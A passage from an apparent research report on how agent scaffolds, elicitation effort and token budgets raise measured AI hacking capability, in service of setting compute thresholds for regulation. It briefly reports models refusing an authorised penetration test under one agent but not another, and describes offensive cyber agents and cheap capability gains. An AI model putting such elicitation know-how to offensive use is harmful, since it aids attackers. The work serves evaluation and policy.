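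The improved agent made GPT-4o write down its reasoning before each action, gave it more security software and let it see its whole history. With these changes, the same model went from solving 43 tasks with ten attempts per task to 79 with five. Using o1-preview to write the plans added only two more. Longer runs do not explain the gain from 43 to 79. When the team cut each attempt from 30 steps to ten, the version with o1-preview's plans still solved 77 tasks, using at most half as many steps per task as the basic agent with ten attempts.

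No single change was essential. The largest loss from removing one component was eight tasks, when the team switched off a feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format. EnIGMA's developers had credited their interactive tools, but Palisade prohibited such tools and scored higher. (EnIGMA's 72 was out of all 100 tasks, so even the gap between the two scores is partly a matter of counting.)

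*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) says the work took about five weeks. Turtayev and colleagues do not give the cost of running the models, except to say that o1-preview was too expensive for repeated attempts. Petrov and Volkov also say the score rose from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. GPT-4o started at 31% with one attempt.

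Some of the answers may have been in the training data. Turtayev and colleagues asked their agent to submit flags without working on the tasks, and it got nine right, seven of them almost at once. GPT-4o still solved at least 70 of the remaining 76 tasks. But the test does not detect when a model partly recalls a solution while working on a task, and the team suspected this had happened at least once.

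The re-test shows that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a capability that the basic agent had mostly missed. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 had the same capability a year earlier, because the team reports no run of GPT-4 with the improved agent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o with the basic agent, so it might have done very well with the improved one. It might also have gained less than GPT-4o, because the command-formatting feature was specific to GPT-4o. Given ten attempts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved more than half of the tasks even with the basic agent. If the capability threshold were solving half of the tasks, that version would have passed it through repeated attempts alone.

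### What $36 and $7,500 bought

Some of these gains cost very little. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, without outside help. On 36 InterCode-CTF tasks set aside for testing, the model solved 58% with one attempt. With a budget of eight hours on a single H100 chip, costing less than $36, they raised the score to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

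The most effective method was to have the model revise its own prompt after each failure and try again. Its score comes from several attempts and the baseline from one, so part of the gain is due to repetition. But the revised prompts also beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts, so pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would get from a model. Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs also improved the results, but it is not elicitation in the strict sense.

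Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can retry as often as they like on a file copied to their own computer, but a login page may lock them out after a few failures. In that case only pass@1 matters, and the low-compute methods that rely on retries are mostly unavailable. Attackers have to improve the agent in advance on practice tasks, which takes more compute. A threshold based on pass@10 may therefore be right for code analysis but too low for attacks on a live network.

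In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov outsourced elicitation by offering $7,500 in prizes for AI agents that could compete with human teams on 20 capture-the-flag challenges. They had chosen the difficulty so that Palisade's own agent, which had achieved the 95% result, would solve about half. It solved 14, but four of the seven agents solved 19. Of these four, one took about 500 hours of work and another took 17, according to their developers, and a third was Anthropic's Claude Code with a suitable prompt. Because the agents used different models, the competition shows what AI agents could do at the time but doesn't measure how much elicitation improved any one model.

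A week later, some of the same agents entered a larger contest with 62 challenges. The best one, CAI, solved 20. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five and the team's older agent only two, largely because about two-thirds of the challenges required a connection to another machine and these agents had not been set up to make one. But CAI failed with Sonnet 4 on the simulated networks where Singer and colleagues tested it alongside other published systems. An agent can draw out nearly all of a model's capability on one kind of task and almost none on another, so testers who rely on one good agent will still miss capabilities.

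### Professionals and agents on a live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made a more realistic comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. With permission, they let ten security professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity. The team also built its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs copies of itself or other models, keeps notes and has a separate module check each finding. Four of the agents ran on GPT-5 and either received a score or clearly failed.

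| Agent | Model | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | none |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| ARTEMIS | Sonnet 4, with five models taking turns as supervisor | 9 | 95.2 |

Incalmo found nothing because its fixed sequence of tasks stalled while it was still exploring the network. This was one run on one network, with a goal Incalmo's developers hadn't designed it for. Still, it is the best available evidence on whether Incalmo's performance carries over to other targets, and it suggests that results on simulated networks are a poor guide to performance on real ones.

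GPT-5 scored 2.7 times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent, and 1.4 times as high as with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The gain in findings was smaller, six instead of four, because much of the score depends on how difficult and severe the vulnerabilities are. Some of the gain also comes from more computation at run time. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the first ten were counted. The full run cost $291.

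The version with several models cost $944 and achieved the headline result, second place ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues attribute its lead over the GPT-5 version to Sonnet 4's greater knowledge of security. That is doubtful, because the two models scored about the same with CyAgent, and GPT-5 did better on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks. The mixture of supervisors or luck could explain the lead equally well. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few runs for statistical tests.

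ARTEMIS hardly helped on Cybench. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with it and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS gives a model no new security knowledge and only helps it plan and keep track of long jobs, which matters little on short exercises. A tester who compared the two agents only on Cybench would have concluded that GPT-5 had no further capability to elicit.

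Two other agents, Claude Code running on Sonnet 4 and MAPTA running on GPT-5, scored zero because their models refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same two models without refusals, so the zeros reflect how the agents presented the task rather than a lack of ability.

ARTEMIS did not bring out GPT-5's full ability either. It had missed several vulnerabilities that the professionals found, so the team ran it again on four of them with hints of varying detail, and it found each one at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could carry out the attacks but had trouble noticing where to look, which a moderately skilled human partner could help with.

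## Experiments that vary the scaffold and the model separately

Palisade's InterCode-CTF results lacked a run of the older GPT-4 with the improved agent. An experiment that runs every model with every scaffold leaves no such gap. Researchers can then split the score of model $m$ with scaffold $s$ into four parts:

$$\text{score}_{m,s} = \mu + M_m + S_s + I_{m,s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all runs. $M_m$ is how far model $m$'s average across scaffolds lies above or below $\mu$, and $S_s$ is how far scaffold $s$'s average across models lies above or below it. The remainder, $I_{m,s}$, is specific to the pair of model and scaffold. In the Naptime re-test, GPT-4 Turbo gained 80 points on buffer overflows and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained two, so a large part of GPT-4 Turbo's gain was specific to its pairing with the scaffold.

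A regulator would like the pair's share to be small, because testers could then measure a gain on one model and apply it to smaller models without re-testing them. If the share is large, every model near the compute limit needs its own re-test, preferably with several scaffolds.

### METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2024 to estimate roughly how much safety margin testers should leave for later improvements. The experiment used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service or answering science questions with the help of a browser. METR had not used any of them to develop its agents.

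METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one let the model run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and the scaffold took the one a reward model rated highest. METR trained this reward model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

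METR ran all four scaffolds with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It also ran the basic scaffold with two earlier versions of GPT-4, the raw model and the first public release. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI had probably built it on a different raw model, which would have mixed the effect of changing the raw model with the effect of later changes.

With the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30%. OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, therefore added about 25 percentage points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's improvements to the scaffold then raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

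Only the last eight points are elicitation in the strict sense, since post-training changes the weights. Even those points involved a little training, because the reward model was a fine-tuned copy of the model it rated. Each score also has a margin of error of about six points, so if the two margins are independent, the data are consistent with a gain from elicitation of anywhere between zero and about 16 points. A larger token budget would probably not have changed the scores much, as they had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task.

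METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for agent work. However, two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold when run with the same model.

METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks whose difficulty would separate these particular agents, and it included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in them. This selection could exaggerate every difference in the experiment. The team had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, and a better prompt would have shrunk the 25-point difference.

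Other reasons point the opposite way, and they matter more for a compute limit. Few of the tasks tested dangerous capabilities (two of the 195 were hacking exercises), and OpenAI may have trained its models less for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy gains on them. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and skipped some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also developed its scaffolds mostly on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher with equal effort, so the gap between the two models may be smaller than it looked, and the eight points may be a larger fraction of that gap. That uncertainty affects any attempt to convert METR's result into training compute.

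### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Two years later, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a very different view in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026). They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of the accuracy and cost of AI agents on a range of tests. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. For most tests, HAL has results for both a scaffold made for that test and a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

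In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of progress. The hundredfold figure comes from charts that show the cheapest way to reach each level of accuracy with each scaffold, so the two costs being compared may come from different models. That would be more worrying for a compute limit, because a cheap model with the specialised scaffold would be matching an expensive model without it.

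The effects varied widely between models. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis for research, the specialised scaffold made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the switch helped some models and made others worse. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order, compared with 50% if the order had been reshuffled at random. Across all the tests, gains shared by every model were about as common as mixed results.

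Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They fitted a regression of the form

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{accuracy}) = \beta\,\log(\text{price}) + \text{benchmark} + \text{model or scaffold} + \text{error}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, so a one-point improvement counts for more near 0% or 100% than near the middle. The researchers first ran a regression with only price and benchmark, which explained about 52% of the variance (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). They then added either the models or the scaffolds and compared how much each improved the fit. This order was necessary because most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so a regression that started with scaffolds would have attributed differences in benchmark difficulty to the scaffolds.

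The claim is narrow because the regression holds price constant. Stronger models usually cost more, so the price term accounts for part of the difference between models. The result therefore describes performance at a given price, and a regulator who cares whether a model can do something at all needs the comparison without price.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed about 30,000 individual runs from the same leaderboard, using a statistical model much like the four-part equation above, but did not control for price. With all nine benchmarks pooled, they found about even odds that models varied more than scaffolds. They also found an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does. With a new scaffold, an agent can therefore solve many tasks it failed before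 and lose others, while its total score barely changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of safe behaviour rather than capability. It estimates that the scaffold's average effect is close to zero, and that its interaction with the choice of test is about three times as large.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published research from its code. These values are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The lowest could be anywhere between 0.00 and 0.58. Adding similar tasks would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of such tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most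 0.10 on the same scale.

The size of the gains on HAL also depends heavily on the general-purpose scaffold that Gundlach and colleagues used as their baseline. They say that many of the other scaffolds would have looked amazing beside a baseline without tools. A stronger baseline would have shrunk the gains. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their tests, a weakness that Incalmo showed on a live network. The researchers call their post a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under their guidance.

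### Scaffolds that suit one model and hurt another

Controlled experiments with newer models avoid some of these problems. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in CORE-Bench Hard and ran three models, each with three scaffolds, on the resulting 39 tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
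| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. There were only 39 tasks, so its lead of 100% to 92.3% with Opus 4.6 could be luck, and some of the runs used different reasoning settings. The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 is too large to be luck, and the reasoning setting can't explain it because both runs used the same one. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read more than half of its answers off a picture of a graph, often after failing to get the original code running. It almost never did this with Codex.

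Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. If a user had always picked the best scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would each have solved all 39. Repeated attempts with one scaffold would also have solved some of the tasks that a single run failed. But an attacker who can check answers can try several scaffolds as easily as several attempts, and a score from a single scaffold doesn't measure what they could achieve that way.

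In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. He registered his predictions in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds, giving each model three attempts at every question. The simplest scaffold was ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second made a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

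He had expected the gap between the best and worst scaffolds to shrink as models improved. Among the three Anthropic models, the gap shrank on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively. The planner-actor-rater scaffold improved all three models' scores on those questions, and Opus gained the most. The score of GPT-5.5, a leading model from another developer, varied by only six points across scaffolds.

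Several weaknesses make the 28-point gap less certain. ReAct had a different web browser and no text editor, so its low score reflects tools as well as structure. A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic runs, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, which may have made explicit planning steps more useful than they normally are.

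Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion about weaker models. *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, differed between scaffolds by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Two models are weak evidence for that. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores also rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, but it changed the test environments and token limits at the same time.

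A better scaffold lowers the training compute at which models become dangerous only if it improves weaker models enough to make them dangerous. Published experiments that vary the scaffold and the model separately give conflicting results on whether weaker or stronger models usually gain more.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models, so one might expect these agents to beat the general scaffolds of a small nonprofit such as METR. A critical post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, says METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than either agent and attributes much of the recent progress in real use to such products.

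METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests the first of these claims. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need for them. METR had already measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, a scaffold in which copies of the model advise, propose actions and rate them. It then measured Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

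To test whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second leaned toward Triframe, METR's scaffold. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's token budget, from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

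METR acknowledges that the comparison has limits. METR's versions of the two products were unpolished, and a model that OpenAI had tuned for Codex might have done better with it than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts that the time horizon would have more than doubled. People mostly use these products interactively, while in METR's tasks the model works alone. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The critic could therefore be right about everyday use even if the products add nothing on METR's tasks.

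METR had also, in effect, given each model the scaffold that suited it. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe. The experiment shows that a commercial scaffold performs little better than a good general one that suits the model. A scaffold that does not suit the model could still make it perform much worse.

### One model with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

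One of the largest recent differences in score between harnesses came from ARC-AGI-3, a harmless puzzle test. A model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

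ARC Prize, which runs the test, designed its Standard harness to be minimal and the same for all developers. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap hardly changes when the setting is the same. At maximum reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning was set to none.

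The better score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. This rules out the usual explanation that a better scaffold scores higher because it uses more computation.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. OpenAI explains that with the official harness, the model had to work out the game afresh before every move. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding. Astra gained more points (36 at maximum reasoning, compared with Sol's 25), but Sol's score almost tripled while Astra's rose by little more than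 half, so even here it is hard to say which model gained more.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly mislead. Press reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Much of the apparent jump between the models was due to the difference in test conditions.

### Modest gains or large ones

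METR's two experiments, run two years apart with different models and scaffolds, support the case for modest gains. In both, work on the scaffold added little or no measurable capability to a model that its developer had already trained for agent work. Developers now train models extensively on multi-step tasks, so the models have learned much of the planning and checking that scaffolds once had to supply. The large differences in other experiments often come from a scaffold that doesn't suit the model. CORE-Agent led GPT-5.4 to guess from pictures, and the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 removed a memory that OpenAI's models have in OpenAI's own products. On this reading, a competent tester with a suitable scaffold will find most of what a model can do.

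Those who expect large gains can reply that the tester has to know which scaffold is suitable. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are recent models with plenty of post-training, yet the choice of scaffold moved GPT-5.4's score by 44 points and Opus 4.7's by up to 28. There is also no safe default. ReAct did as well as Claude Code in METR's test of Opus 4.5, but *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found it the worst of four scaffolds for all three models it tried on simulated customer service, though with only 15 tasks each. METR's results also come largely from the kind of technical work that developers train for most. Hazardous tasks may be further from that training, as METR warned in 2024.

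Differences in the baselines explain much of the disagreement, because a gain measured from a lower baseline is larger even if the best achievable score is the same. METR's baseline scaffolds were simple and general but worked well with the models it tested. Its basic 2024 scaffold beat two public agents, and ReAct and Triframe performed about as well as commercial products. By contrast, ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves, and HAL's general-purpose scaffold made every model act through Python code, which may have suited some models less well than others.

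The tasks also differ. A model needs to keep its reasoning in a game whose rules emerge over hundreds of moves, but this matters much less for a bug it can fix in one session. Another part of the explanation is how the studies treat cost. METR gave its agents generous budgets and counted successes, so a scaffold that reached the same success rate for a hundredth of the price would have shown no gain, whereas Gundlach and colleagues would have counted it among their strongest results. The right measure for a compute limit depends on the attacker. A well-funded group can pay for the inefficient scaffold, but a lone criminal may be able to afford the attack only with the hundredfold saving.

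The evidence suggests that gains over a good scaffold that fits the model are modest, at least on software tasks. But a regulator rarely knows whether the scaffold behind a published score fitted the model well. The cheapest remedy is to test each model near the limit with its developer's own scaffold and a few others, and to count the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for measuring maximum capability. This would have revealed the 44 points that GPT-5.4 lost with CORE-Agent and the 36 that Astra lost with the Standard harness. It would not reveal gains from scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

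## Larger token budgets in older and newer models

Experiments with scaffolds have had mixed results on whether weak or strong models gain more. The pattern is clearer for token budgets, at least in cyber tests, where AISI has found that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones. This helps anyone setting a compute limit, because a gain confined to the newest models doesn't change the threshold compute. But AISI's figures suggest that they can rely on this more for models about a year behind the frontier than for those just behind it.

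### How a cap cuts off the longest tasks

Reading counts towards the token budget, and an agent re-reads its working history every time it acts. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens uses 2.5 million tokens in about 25 actions.

The history also has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested holds 200,000 tokens, which a long run would eventually fill. Their software avoids this with context compaction. When the history passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier steps, and the run continues.

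Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post to that study, compares the time a skilled human needs for each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete it. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The fit is rough, and AISI also gives figures that imply a steeper rise, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one.

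A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and doesn't affect short ones. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At the same rate, a model would reach the 2.5 million token cap in AISI's standard tests before finishing any task that would take an expert more than about an hour and 40 minutes.

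Some models need far fewer tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower hacking suite on every attempt within that cap, although each would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models from different years, but acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do.

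### Capability as a curve

Testers do not have to run a model separately at every budget. They can run it once with a large budget, note when it solved each task, and work out what it would have scored with less. Suppose that run $i$ ends with score $s_i$ and first reaches that score after $\kappa_i$ tokens. Over $N$ runs, the average score at budget $t$ is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

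where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the run got there within the budget and 0 otherwise. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, though only for that scaffold. The method also assumes that the model would have worked in the same way with a smaller allowance.

AISI published curves of this kind in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It worked with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks, using compaction or a similar method. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI, these limits are 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.

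Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which is about five points per doubling. Older models improved too, but less than newer ones. The samples were large enough to show this pattern but too small to estimate the curves precisely, and AISI warns that the points where the curves flatten could shift.

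McFadyen and colleagues later analysed AISI's results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to reach higher final scores, and their scores rose faster once they had begun to solve tasks. Both measures had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date, where 1 would be a perfect match. Newer models also solved harder tasks, solved them more reliably across attempts, and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

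Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step cyberattack, with up to 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, apparently because it could get no further into the attack. The newest, Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but with most of the steps completed. The three models in between were still improving. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* shows that GPT-4o, from 2024, levels off early on the same simulation, while the newest models improve steeply after the first million tokens.

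### When an older model catches up

Time horizons make it possible to compare two models at two budgets. AISI estimated them for hacking tasks at a success rate of 80%.

| | With 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

AISI does not name the model in the first row, but it is presumably the older of the two, since the frontier has moved past it. Its time horizon grew by just over three hours, while the frontier's grew by 12. The older model's smaller gain can still lower the threshold compute. Suppose that a regulator regards a one-hour horizon as dangerous. With the small budget, only the newest models reach that horizon. With the large one, the older model reaches it too, and if it took less training compute, the threshold compute drops to its level.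 If the regulator had chosen eight hours instead, neither would reach it with the small budget, and only the newest would with the large one. The re-test would then establish a threshold compute based only on the newest models.

An older model can reach a newer one's starting level if its gain from a larger token budget is at least as large as the gap between them. With 2.5 million tokens, the newest models had horizons three times as long as the older model's. The older model's horizon then grew sixfold with a larger budget, which took it past the newest models' starting level. Sonnet 4.5 is much further behind. AISI estimates its horizon at 16 minutes with the small budget, so the horizon would have to grow 7.5-fold to reach two hours.

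Models that far behind probably gain much less than that. AISI found that for models released over the past year, the frontier trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling time of the horizon at the small budget as 67 to 91 days. Call this doubling time $d$, and let $G$ be the factor by which the larger budget lengthens the horizon of whichever model is at the frontier. Then

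$$G(t)=G(0)\cdot 2^{\,0.6\,t/d},$$

which means that $G$ itself doubles every 112 to 152 days. It now stands at about seven. Going back 2.8 doublings, or 10 to 14 months, brings it down to one, which would mean that the larger budget made no difference at all.

This can't be literally true, since OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was still improving at 50 million tokens. A line fitted to a handful of models is a poor guide to any one of them. But the estimate agrees with the flat curves for older models on the range, and it suggests that very large budgets have become useful for hacking mostly in recent models. Release dates are also only a proxy for training compute here.

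The 14-hour figure is the least certain of the four in the table. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate is an extrapolation. A few weeks earlier, AISI wrote that without the small cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Measurements by another group, Lyptus Research, offer some support, though they use a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from 2 million to 10 million.

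### Lack of ability or the wrong scaffold

The older models' flat curves are reassuring only if they reflect what those models can do, but they could also reflect the scaffold. AISI gave all its models much the same simple scaffold. This makes the comparison fair, but the scaffold may suit newer models better. Compaction, for instance, requires the model to summarise its own work, and a model that leaves out an important detail may use the rest of its budget rediscovering it.

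AISI says it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, but it thinks the ability to use a long budget depends on the model, because models differed so much with the same type of scaffold. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an extreme case. One of its two unnamed models hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but simulating larger budgets barely improved its score. The model was apparently using its tokens without making progress.

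But a model can fail at a task even when it has the necessary skills. Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex on multi-stage attacks and found that the model knew the individual techniques but could not reliably put them in order and adapt them over a long run. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* adds that other scaffolds might be necessary to find the model's upper limit. The Incalmo toolkit supplied planning and record-keeping to Sonnet 3.5, which then did far better on simulated networks.

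Results also depend on how testers divide the tokens. On their five non-cyber benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Older models tended to benefit more from the split on all five. Some of the newest models did worse with it, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on FrontierMath. These correlations are weak evidence because they cover only six models, but they suggest that giving every model one long run favors newer models. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that long runs can also fall short on open-ended tasks, where agents improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens.

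The correction is probably small for hacking. Splitting the budget helped most on exam-style questions. In hacking, a model works step by step in an environment where the effects of its earlier actions persist. On the three benchmarks with this kind of setup, splitting the budget added only three to six points on average, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues did not test splitting on the cyber tasks.

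The oldest models therefore seem to have levelled off mainly because they lacked ability, but their curves do not set an upper limit on what they can do. A proper test would give the older models the large budget again with a scaffold that keeps better notes or restarts failed runs, and AISI's published comparisons do not include one. Until someone runs that test, a regulator has more reason to trust a flat curve from a model that failed near the start of an attack than one from a model that got most of the way and lost track of what it was doing.

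### Where extra tokens bought little

The clearest case is HealthBench, where all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of cases in which a model reached a fixed pass mark from 50% to 78%. Some of that rise probably comes from noise in the automatic grader. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out on average, but a case counts as solved if any of the ten attempts passes, which favours answers that the grader overrated.

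Two software benchmarks also showed little gain. Going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, and going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 on TerminalBench. But the starting budgets were already large. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Few of the failed SWE-Bench Pro runs had used up their budget. Most had ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, which a larger budget would not fix.

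AISI's explanation is that more tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If that is right, a flat curve on medical questions is no reason to expect one in hacking, where an agent can see from the target whether its attack worked.

One comparison suggests that attackers gain more from extra spending than defenders do. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, on attack and defense tasks. On Cybench, which tests attack skills, the model solved 76.1% of the challenges with up to $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with up to $2.10. When it investigated past attacks using security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The defense comparison used higher limits, which leave less room for improvement, so the two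 results are not strictly comparable.

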